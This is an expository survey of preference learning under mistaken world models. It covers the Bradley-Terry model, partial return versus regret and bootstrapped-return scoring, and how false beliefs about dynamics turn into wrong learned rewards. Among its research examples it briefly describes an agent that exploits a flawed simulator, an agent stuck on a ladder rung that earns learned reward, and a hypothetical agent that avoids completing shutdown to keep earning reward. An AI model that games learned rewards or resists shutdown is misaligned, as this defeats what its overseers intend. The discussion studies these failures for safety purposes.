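# Preference Learning Under a Wrong World Model and Its Safety Consequences

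## Dynamics models, learned preferences and where errors enter

In preference learning, an AI system gets its goal from people's judgments of behaviour instead of from a formula that a programmer writes. People compare two clips of a robot, correct its path, switch it off or demonstrate the task themselves, and an algorithm looks for a scoring rule that would explain those responses. The system then searches for behaviour that scores well. Both steps depend on assumptions about how the world responds to actions. Someone who prefers one path to another usually has a view about where each path leads, and a system that plans ahead needs to predict what its actions will do. If the person's view or the system's predictions are wrong, the system can learn a wrong goal or pursue a right one badly, and the feedback may not look unusual.

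### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. For example, a household robot might have to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to the living room. Its state is its position and the condition of the cup, full or spilled. Its actions are steps in four directions. The dynamics, or transition function (T), give the probability of each next state after an action in a given state. A step onto a wet tile, for instance, might spill the tea one time in three. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

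A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good it is. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, delivering the cup has a reward of 10, and a spill has a reward of −20 and ends the trip. The return is the sum of these rewards. If nothing spills, the three-step route across the kitchen tiles has a return of 10 − 3 = 7, and the six-step route along the hallway carpet has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. Most work also discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by the t-th power of a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the two returns fall to about 5.4 and 1.2. The carpet route's return falls more because the cup is delivered later.

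### From comparisons to a reward model

Good reward functions are hard to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would capture the task. They instead asked people which of two video clips, each one or two seconds long, they preferred. They used the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward at each moment in a clip.

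The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The tea robot's two routes have undiscounted totals of 7 and 4, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95, that a person with these rewards would pick the tile route. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. They also allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 0.95 to 0.91.

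During training, the choices are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can determine only differences in reward, so adding 100 points to both routes changes no prediction.

The agent then needs a policy that gets a high predicted reward. It can find one by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that led to higher predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues did this while still collecting comparisons, so that people kept judging the agent's newest behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

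Trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so many agents do part of it in a world model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes a world model as an internal simulator in which an agent can rehearse the future before it acts, but warns that the literature uses the term inconsistently. In the older and narrower sense, a world model is an approximation (T-hat) of the transition function. An agent can run it forward step by step to produce simulated rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions that never took place. The same world model can serve many goals because one component represents what the world does and another represents what the agent should want. Each component can therefore be wrong independently of the other.

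Language models are a partial exception. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual method for these models treats the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and each prompt as independent of the rest. There is no next state to predict, so T drops out of the mathematics. But the response still affects the reader, and a rater who cares about those effects has to guess what they will be.

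### Four versions of the dynamics

Up to four different accounts of how the world works are in play when an agent learns from a person and then plans.

| Dynamics | What it is | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics (T) | How the world in fact responds to actions | The tiles are dry and nothing spills |
| Believed dynamics (T-H) | How the person giving feedback thinks it responds | One tile crossing in three ends in a spill |
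| Assumed dynamics | What the learning algorithm uses to interpret the feedback | The person knows that the tiles are dry |
| Planning model (T-hat) | The world model in which the agent tries out policies | The tiles are dry, but a table is missing from the floor plan |

The learned reward goes wrong when the algorithm assumes different dynamics from those the person believes in. A false belief alone does not cause this error. If somebody avoids the tiles because they look slippery, an algorithm that interprets the choice using that person's own belief could correctly infer a dislike of spills. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, made this point about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An action that looks like a blunder in the real world may be close to optimal in the world as the person pictures it,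 and an algorithm that assumes the two worlds are the same learns the wrong reward. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, find this assumption throughout standard methods, often with no sign that the designers noticed they were making it.

The formula used by Christiano and colleagues adds up the rewards inside a clip and contains no transition function. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that the person's beliefs about what follows the clip don't affect their choice. In their chess example, a player whose only goal is to win will often prefer the clip in which the opponent's queen is captured, because the capture is likely to help them win later. A reward fitted to the clips alone may assign value to the capture itself.

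The assumed dynamics can also be a rough estimate. A chatbot has access to the user's text and clicks but not their aims or mood, so it has to infer this hidden part of the state with a model learned from data. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analysed how this affects a reward fitted by the Bradley-Terry method. Under conditions that keep errors from compounding over time, their bound on the reward error has three terms. The first comes from sampling and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second comes from a technical device that keeps the estimate stable. The third comes from the inaccuracy of the learned model, and more comparisons do not reduce it.

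Mistaken beliefs about the agent's skill are easy to confuse with mistaken beliefs about the world's dynamics. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) showed that people's beliefs about the agent's skill change the preferences they give. For example, a rater may approve of a fast road along a cliff because they assume the car will never swerve. The rater can understand the road perfectly and still be wrong about the agent's policy.

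### Where the errors come in

Error can enter at three points: in the person's head, in the material the person sees, and in the planning that comes after.

The tea robot shows how a false belief gets into a reward. Suppose the person compares the two planned routes before the robot moves, and thinks that the second step on the tiles causes a spill one time in three. The tile route is then worth −2 + (1/3)(−20) + (2/3)(9), or about −2.7, to the person, against 4 for the carpet. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person will choose the carpet more than 99 times in 100. Suppose the algorithm assumes the person knows the tiles are dry. If it leaves the other numbers alone, it can explain these choices only by adding a penalty of about 9.7 points for touching the tiles, so it mistakes the person's belief about spills for an aversion to tiles.

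A person with correct beliefs can still give misleading preference labels when the simulated rollouts are wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two simulated runs through a maze, one of seven steps and one of three, where the shorter run passes through a wall. A rater asked which run does the task better may well choose the shorter one, despite knowing that walls are solid, because the question is about the task. The label then rewards behaviour that only the faulty simulator permits. The *RENEW* experiments do not show how often human raters would answer this way, because a program generated the labels.

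Finally, an agent can optimise a good reward in a bad world model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. In some rollouts, the agent's movements kept the monsters from firing at all, and it could also make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither is possible in the real game, so a policy that relies on these tricks fails there. The case involved no human feedback and the reward was correct, so the failure came from the learned model alone. Researchers call the general problem model exploitation, in which one policy scores higher than another in the world model but lower in reality.

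### Why this is a safety problem

The tea robot plans well, and its reward model predicts the person's choices about as well as any model could, but it still acts against what the person would want if they knew the tiles were dry. This failure differs from those behind many worries about AI, in which a system is incompetent or pursues something other than what its training rewarded. If someone blocks the hallway, the tile route scores 7 − 9.7 = −2.7, which is worse than standing still, so the robot never delivers the tea.

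That error is only a nuisance, but the opposite one is more worrying. Suppose the tiles cause a spill one time in three, but the person thinks they are safe. The algorithm uses the true figure and models the person as knowing it too. The person prefers the tiles by 3 points. With the step costs and the delivery reward fixed, the algorithm can reproduce that preference only by giving a spill +9 points, the same as the last step of a successful delivery. The learned reward therefore represents the person as indifferent to spills, when they were only unaware of the risk. The same arithmetic would apply to injuries caused by a heavier robot or a car.

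Ordinary checks are poor at catching this. Researchers usually test whether a reward model predicts comparisons it has not seen, but those comparisons come from people with the same false belief, so the wrong reward passes. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give the related example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boredom predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

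People will sometimes notice when the robot behaves oddly, and correct both it and their own beliefs. But Shaheen and colleagues observe that a cautious user may stop the robot every time it approaches the supposed danger, and so never see the evidence that would change their mind.

Deciding what the robot should do instead is also a philosophical problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes an agent that follows the preferences revealed in a person's behaviour from one that does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. The second aim avoids many errors that come from limited information, but it requires somebody to correct the preferences people express, and Gabriel notes that this correction is no longer purely empirical. In the tea example the correction is easy because the facts about the tiles are not in dispute. Where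 the facts are uncertain, a system that overrides people on the ground that they are misinformed may itself have the wrong dynamics model.

### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on these questions is mathematical. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that ranking reversals between a world model and reality are essentially unavoidable once the agent has a wide enough choice of policies. The theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, but it does not establish how often a reversal matters in practice.

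Experiments with simulated people are useful because the researcher writes the true reward and can measure exactly how far the learned reward departs from it. However, simulated people make only the mistakes they were programmed to make.

Experiments with real people can establish that their beliefs affect the feedback they give. Shaheen and colleagues randomly told 211 participants either that the ground in a simple grid game was stable or that it was slippery, and their feedback changed with what they came to believe. The study did not train an agent on this feedback.

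Robots and vehicles have real dynamics that nobody designed, so engineers can directly measure how much worse a policy performs outside the simulator. However, a failure on a real road tends to have several causes, and where engineers wrote the reward by hand, the failure is evidence about the planning model, not about preference learning. Language models are the closest to systems that people use every day. Their relevant dynamics include what a user does after reading an answer, and researchers have no exact record of this to check predictions against.

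## How a false belief about the world becomes a false reward

To turn a comparison into a reward, a learning algorithm has to assume what the person added up to score each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula works with any score, so it doesn't determine which one the person used. People need beliefs about the dynamics to judge the decisions in a clip or what is likely to happen after it, but not to score only the events in it. Whether a false belief ends up in the learned reward depends largely on which score the algorithm assumes.

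### Three scores for the same clip

Take a clip that starts in state s_0, ends in state s_T and contains the actions a_0 to a_(T−1). The simplest score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t)

Christiano and colleagues used this score, the partial return, and most later work has kept it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object to it with the example of a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape, which brings a small penalty. The first clip has the higher partial return, but hardly anyone would prefer it.

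Their alternative scores the decisions. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The difference Q* − V* is the advantage of the action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Adding the advantages along the clip gives

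cumulative advantage = Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)]

Regret is the optimal advantage with the sign reversed, or V* − Q*. Both V* and Q* average over what may happen next, so anyone who scores clips by regret or advantage relies on a transition function.

Marklund and Van Roy keep the partial return and add the person's expectations at the end:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

V is the future return that the person expects from the final state, given the dynamics and later behaviour they imagine. It has no asterisk here because this expectation need not be correct.

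The main example is a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The numbers here are added for illustration, to make the three scores easy to compare. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, the treasure in cell 7 gives a reward of 10, each step gives a reward of -1, and the robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it moves one step left to cell 1, and in clip B it moves two steps right to cell 4.

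| Score | Person who knows the edge is a wall | Person who thinks the grid wraps around |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A: −1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | A: −2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | A: 3, B: 5 | A: 8, B: 5 |

The partial return is higher for A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. The other two scores are higher for B if the person knows about the wall and higher for A if they don't. The gap between the clips is the same under both of these scores, because both clips start in the same cell and nothing is random.

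Chance can make a clip's bootstrapped return and its advantage differ. If a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, its bootstrapped return is high because it includes the winnings, but its advantage is negative because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

### Reward on the wrong cell

Suppose the person scores clips by cumulative advantage and thinks the grid wraps around. They consider pushing left from cell 1 the best possible move because they expect the robot to come out next to the treasure. The algorithm correctly models the edge as solid and interprets the scores as if the person did too. In the real grid, that push leaves the robot where it was and wastes a step. It can be the best move only if it earns a reward of its own, so the algorithm infers that the person likes to see the robot press against the wall.

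A robot that maximises this reward does what would be best in the world the person imagines. If it starts in cell 1, 2 or 3, it goes to the left edge and stays there, never reaching the treasure. The person wanted the treasure throughout, and the algorithm's model of the grid was accurate.

Assuming partial return also turns a false belief into a false reward, and does so more directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, considers a person who scores by bootstrapped return and an algorithm that assumes partial return. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. The reward for the starting state is the same on both sides, so the person's choice depends on the future return they expect from each destination. The algorithm has no term for expected future return. With enough comparisons linking all the states, the reward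 it learns for each state equals the person's expected future return from that state, plus a constant. This holds whether or not the person's expectations are accurate. In the seven-cell row, cell 1 would earn as much reward as cell 6, which really is next to the treasure.

This is a mistake in credit assignment, the problem of deciding which part of a clip led to the judgment of the whole. The person's judgment was partly about events after the clip, but the algorithm has to attribute it to something in the clip. An agent's faulty model can also cause credit assignment errors by producing clips of events that could not happen, but here the clips are accurate.

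### The ledge and the long road

This is how the tea robot came to infer a dislike of tiles that didn't exist. An illustrative example with higher stakes shows how large such errors can be and how much of the error a learner could detect in real data. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that the person compares whole plans by their expected return.

A robot can reach its destination by a ledge or by a long road. Arriving by the ledge is worth 6, arriving by the road 2, falling −100 and standing still 0. The algorithm has the true chance of a fall and models the person as knowing it too.

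In Case A, the person fears a safe ledge. They think the chance of falling is 0.3, but it is 0. To them the ledge is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−100) = −25.8, so they choose the road. The algorithm uses the true chance of falling, so it has to explain the choice with a penalty on the ledge itself. A penalty of 6 − (−25.8) = 31.8 reproduces the person's valuation. If the road later closes, leaving only the ledge, the robot's learned reward for crossing is −25.8, so it stays where it is.

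**Case B: the person trusts a dangerous ledge.** The person thinks the chance of falling is 0, but it is 0.3. They value the ledge at 6 and choose it. The algorithm solves 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × f = 6 for f, the value of falling, and gets f = 6, so the learned reward makes falling as good as arriving.

On the original ledge, the robot in case B does no worse than the person, since both would cross. The extra harm appears when the robot comes to, say, a second ledge that is visibly crumbling, where it correctly puts the chance of a fall at 0.9. The person can see the danger too and would refuse to cross, because by their own values crossing is worth 0.6 − 90 = −89.4. The robot still values it at 6. The person's false belief about the first ledge would have misled them only there, but the robot has learned it as a reward, which it applies to every ledge.

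Intermediate beliefs lead to errors of intermediate size. If the person thinks the chance of a fall is q and the algorithm uses p, the learned gap between arriving and falling is the true gap multiplied by q/p. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the gap shrinks from 106 to about 35, and the learned value of a fall is −29.

The algorithm can recover these sizes only if the person's choices are noisy enough to show how strong each preference is. In case B the two plans are 4 points apart, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person picks the ledge 98 times in 100. Because the person sometimes picks the road, a thousand comparisons would measure the gap to within about half a point. In case A the gap is 27.8 points, and the person would pick the ledge about once in a trillion comparisons. In practice the person would always pick the road, and a penalty of 20 or 50 would explain that as well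 as 31.8 does. The algorithm could recover the true figure if the person were much less consistent and its model included the correct level of inconsistency. For example, if choices depended on only a tenth of the gap, the person would pick the road 94% of the time.

A person who always makes the same choice reveals which option they prefer, but not by how much. In case A, this preference implies only that the ledge penalty is above 4, the difference between the rewards for the two arrivals. The robot refuses a ledge that is its only route if the penalty is above 6, so the preference alone doesn't guarantee that bad outcome. In case B, the preference implies that 4.2 + 0.3 × f exceeds 2, so the inferred reward for a fall, f, must be above about −7.3. That bound is much less alarming than +6, but still far from −100.

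Knox and colleagues proved a related limit in 2022 with an even simpler gamble. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. Someone who judges only outcomes and makes no mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. The ranking is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. The agent therefore can't learn whether to gamble from any number of such answers, even though this person has no false beliefs.

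### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy argue that an algorithm can keep a person's false beliefs out of the reward without identifying them. It fits two functions to the person's choices, r for rewards and V for expectations, then discards V. In the wrap-around grid, V accounts for the person's preference for the left edge, and r still rewards reaching the treasure.

Two axioms support this. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, which are endless sequences of states and actions. The second is that the person can rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over such futures, and prefers the one with the higher expected return as the discount factor approaches 1.

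The second axiom assumes that when people watch a clip, they imagine a continuation produced by some policy and some transition function. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the first clip plus its imagined continuation to the second clip plus its own. The imagined transition function can be wrong, but in the imagined world, the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

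These axioms imply the Alignment Theorem, which states that for some pair (r, V), ranking clips by bootstrapped return reproduces all the person's rankings, and that in any such pair, r correctly represents the person's preferences over complete futures.

The proof starts by subtracting the average reward per step in the imagined future from every reward r. A clip plus its imagined continuation is then worth the adjusted rewards in the clip plus a finite amount V that depends only on the final state, which is a bootstrapped return. The person's beliefs affect both the average and V. But the average is the same in every state, and subtracting the same number from every step of an endless future does not change which future is better. A different pair of r and V might still fit the rankings equally well. The proof rules this out by considering only clips that end in one chosen state. V cancels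 when these clips are compared, and long enough clips of this kind determine r up to its scale and a constant.

The restriction on the imagined world matters for safety because irreversible events can violate it. If the person thinks that a fallen robot stays at the bottom forever and a robot that reaches the goal stays there forever, the long run depends on where things start. Marklund and Van Roy use a two-state example to show that adding a fictitious state can restore the result when preferences violate the axiom. The same method would work for a fall that causes a one-off loss, since both robots could then pass into a common final state, but not for a loss that continues forever.

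The person must also have one fixed transition function in mind, so the model leaves out somebody who is unsure about the ledge and changes their mind after watching a clip of it. The reward must depend on states that the person can observe, and the clips must contain outcomes as well as actions. In case B of the ledge example, an algorithm that fits r and V could learn how bad a fall is only from clips in which the robot falls.

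### Which learner recovers which goals

In practice, the designer doesn't know which score people use, so Marklund and Van Roy checked every combination of the score a person uses and the score an algorithm assumes. They supposed that comparisons are unlimited and, where the person scores by advantage, that the agent knows the true dynamics. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals in each case.

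| What the person scores | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, true or false beliefs | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

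Bootstrapped return does well in the first row because it includes partial return as a special case, with V set to zero everywhere. The advantage-based algorithm fails there because it interprets a preference based on single-step reward as a judgment about which action is optimal. For example, staying in a good state might cost a tiny amount, while leaving it for a bad state costs nothing and every action in the bad state costs 1. A person who scores single steps by partial return prefers leaving, since that step is free. The algorithm then learns that leaving is optimal, and the agent moves to the bad state.

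When people score clips by bootstrapped return and the algorithm assumes partial return, the learned reward depends on which clips people see. Say action a has a reward of 0 and action b a reward of 0.5. If clips with a tend to end in a state the person values at 1, and clips with b in a state they value at −1, the totals are 1 and −0.5. The person picks a, so the algorithm ranks a above b. This can happen even when the person's expectations are perfectly accurate.

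The proposal is weakest in the row with false beliefs and cumulative advantage. A person who judges decisions using false beliefs about the world makes the same choices as someone who has no expectations and directly likes those decisions. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return fits the second case, setting V to zero and putting the false belief into r. It can therefore separate goals from beliefs when people react to what happens in a clip and then add how good or bad they expect the rest to be, but not when they grade the agent's choices. Separating the two in that case requires some evidence about the beliefs themselves, which methods that estimate goals and beliefs together try to use.

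In the three successes with true beliefs, the learned reward ranks policies correctly under the true dynamics, but it may stop doing so if the dynamics change.

### How many comparisons it takes

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Both also think that each move brings the robot closer to the goal with 90% probability and otherwise leaves it in place. One knows that the robot can't pass through the walls, but the other thinks it would come out on the opposite side, which makes every corner look close to the goal.

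The program generated short random walks and sampled each person's choices from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to bootstrapped returns. To make the problem harder, it excluded all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. The algorithm recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1.

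Fifteen thousand answers is a lot for a 25-cell toy problem in which the simulated people followed the assumed formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for most of their simulated robots and 5,500 for each Atari game. The figures aren't directly comparable, because those agents needed a reward good enough to act on, not an accurate number for every state, and their neural networks could generalize from one state to similar ones.

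Learning slows as the person's expectations grow. Multiplying the first person's V by 2, 4 and 8 slowed it markedly. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If two clips look equally promising, an extra point of reward raises the chance of choosing the better one from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect. If the better clip is already 8 points ahead on promise, the same extra point lowers the chance of a contrary answer from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 8,000, a change that would take tens of thousands of comparisons to notice. Large expectations are normal where a lot depends on the distant future, as in the chess example or near a cliff.

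Comparing clips that end in the same state removes V from the difference and speeds up learning, especially when V is large. The designer can arrange this without knowing the person's beliefs, which makes it one of the more practical ideas in this literature. It helps less with irreversible harm. If two clips end at the bottom of the cliff, both contain the fall, and a one-off penalty for falling cancels along with V.

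### Values and advantages mistaken for rewards

Most systems still assume partial return, so it matters how badly an agent behaves when its reward is really an expectation or an advantage. The agent behaves very differently in the two cases.

Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example to show how bad the first can be. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of success. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward and leads straight back to the common state. If the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the goal is worth 20, the best policy averages a reward of about 0.19 per step.

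If the learned reward gives the stepping stone +1, a small part of the value of what it leads to, then staying there earns 1 per step and moving on earns only about 0.21, because the agent has to wait so long for its next turn. So the agent stays, and gets −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. The paper proves that for any fixed degree of confusion between reward and expectation, however slight, this happens once the goal is valuable enough and rare enough.

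The person in this example has no false beliefs, and the stepping stone leads to the goal. False beliefs add a second problem, because the agent may then settle on a stepping stone that does not lead to the goal.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder leading towards a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an agent whose user wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown earn reward because they look promising to the user, but the agent can keep earning reward only if it never finishes shutting down. This hypothetical case shows one way an agent could resist shutdown without valuing its own survival.

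Mistaking an advantage for a reward is much safer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people score by cumulative advantage but the algorithm assumes they score by partial return. The algorithm learns the advantage and uses it as a reward. In every state the best action has an advantage of zero and the others are negative, so no loop can earn a positive total, and a policy earns the maximum of zero only by always taking the best action. The mistake therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also makes learning faster, because the immediate reward already accounts for each action's future consequences.

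This is reassuring only if the person is right about the dynamics. The proof doesn't use the transition function, so it also holds for advantages computed from false beliefs. In that case, the agent reproduces the policy that would be best in the world the person imagines, including the push against the wall.

Estimation error causes another problem. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant added to every step, so the highest learned advantage in a state may be above or below zero. If the learned advantages around some loop add up to a positive total, the agent keeps circling and avoids finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent hurries to finish, even by failing. Knox and colleagues trained on synthetic preferences in 90 small grid worlds, over 1,080 runs, and found that the sign of the best loop's total was a good predictor of whether mistaking advantage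 for reward would help or hurt. As a partial remedy, they included clips that continue after the task has ended, with nothing further happening, which gives the algorithm a fixed zero. This improved performance a great deal but did not eliminate the bias, and they warn against concluding that the partial-return assumption is safe.

If raters score responses by advantage, the highest-scoring response is the right one to give at that point, which would explain why chatbot training can treat each response on its own. But if a rater wrongly guesses how the user will react, that error affects the score too.

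### Which score people use

The choice of score is therefore an empirical question, and so far the evidence is thin. In a 2022 study, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about the route of a delivery van on a grid. They measured how well each score predicted the answers, using a loss that is lower for better predictions and equals 0.69 when each answer is given a 50% probability. Regret did better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return. The typical probability given to the answer a person actually chose was 57% under regret and 54% under partial return. The values of the start and end states also influenced the choices separately, and neither score came close to describing the choices fully.

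The study doesn't show whether advantage or bootstrapped return better explains people's preferences when they misunderstand the world, which is the case that matters most here. The van's moves involved no chance, so the two scores differ only by the value of the starting state. The participants had also learned the rules and practised driving before they judged anything, and the researchers excluded those who misunderstood the task. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

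The effect of end states in the delivery study supports Marklund and Van Roy's view that people's choices include expectations, as do experiments in which people's feedback changed with what they had been led to believe. Marklund and Van Roy cite a remark by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards tend to credit any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. This is weaker evidence, because the remark concerned a run with 1,400 synthetic labels from a program that compared the true rewards inside the clips and had no expectations. A more likely explanation is that the behaviour and the reward that followed it often appeared in the same clip, and the algorithm spread the credit over both.

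*SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret. It requires less knowledge than regret does, because the person only has to understand the dynamics that arise from the policy they are judging, but it still assumes the person is right about those dynamics. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to chains of reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They note that a preference between two unfinished answers can reverse depending on whether the rater imagines a good or a bad continuation. Their training method improved results on mathematics benchmarks, which is some evidence that regret is a useful score but does not establish that raters think this way.

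Training can also change how people score clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained ten people to judge clips by partial return and ten by regret, and compared them with ten untrained people. In both trained groups, the intended score predicted people's answers better than it did for the untrained group. In an unfamiliar game, the training in partial return still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to compute.

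This suggests that training raters to judge only what happens in the clip could be a simple defence against false beliefs. Raters who did so would keep their beliefs about the dynamics out of the labels. But the matching algorithm learned comparatively poor rewards from the labels of participants trained in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test bootstrapped return, and their participants, like those in the delivery study, had learned the true rules of the game before they judged any clips.

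## How sensitive reward inference is to small errors in the dynamics

People's beliefs about the world are never exactly right, and neither are the models that algorithms use to interpret their choices. How much a small error about the dynamics distorts the learned reward depends on which values the algorithm is given. In the ledge example, the algorithm was given the correct value of a safe arrival, so a person who puts the chance of a fall at 0.31 when it is 0.30 throws off the learned gap between arriving and falling by only about 3%. If the algorithm has to learn the value of both outcomes, a tiny error about the dynamics can reverse its conclusions.

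### When two rewards count as the same

An agent uses a reward function to choose between policies, so two reward functions are interchangeable if they rank all policies in the same order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves exactly when this happens in a setting with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the reward may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Two rewards give the same ranking if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

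Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Under any dynamics, the discounted additions cancel over an endless rollout, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same:

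Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

A policy's value is its expected return, so only the average matters. But the average depends on the transition function T, and a change to the reward that leaves the average the same under one transition function usually alters it under another.

### A machine with two states

In an illustrative example, a machine has two states, depending on whether the last item it made was sound or faulty. In both states the owner can run it or wait. Waiting leaves the state unchanged and has a reward of 0. Running it produces a faulty item 10% of the time, whatever the current state.

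Ada values a sound item at 21 and a faulty one at −179. Ben doesn't care about the items but dislikes the noise, so his reward for each run is −1. Both wrongly think 11% of items are faulty.

| | Value of a run if 11% are faulty (their belief) | Value of a run if 10% are faulty (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.89 × 21 − 0.11 × 179 = −1 | 0.90 × 21 − 0.10 × 179 = +1 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 |

Ada's rewards are a redistribution of Ben's under the 11% rate, so the two behave identically. If they choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of expected return, both run the machine 27% of the time, and an observer could never tell them apart from their behavior. At the true rate, however, Ada would do best to always run the machine and Ben to never run it, and any policy that is better for one is worse for the other.

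An algorithm that assumes the owners know the true rate infers that a run is worth −1 to each of them. This is correct for Ben but the opposite of the true value for Ada, though the beliefs are off by only one percentage point. Even a smaller error can reverse the inferred value. If the owners think the rate is 10.1%, this happens for an owner who values a sound item at 201 and a faulty one at −1,799.

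### Why the standard models have no tolerance

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, a rule for how a person's reward leads to their behaviour. The three most common models assume that people act optimally, act Boltzmann-rationally (the noisy rule Ada and Ben follow), or maximise a mixture of reward and randomness, called maximal causal entropy. All three depend on rewards only through expected returns, so redistribution under the dynamics the person believes in doesn't change the behaviour they predict.

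Skalse and Abate's result follows from this. Let T1 be the dynamics the algorithm assumes, T2 the dynamics the person believes in, and T3 the dynamics under which we compare policies. Since T1 and T2 are different, T3 must differ from at least one of them. Redistributing the person's reward under T2 changes neither their behaviour nor the algorithm's estimate, but if T3 differs from T2, it can change the correct ranking of policies under T3. When it does, the estimate must be wrong for one of the two rewards, as it was for Ada. If T3 equals T2, it differs from T1, and redistributing the algorithm's estimate under T1 gives another reward that fits the behaviour equally well but can rank policies differently under T3.

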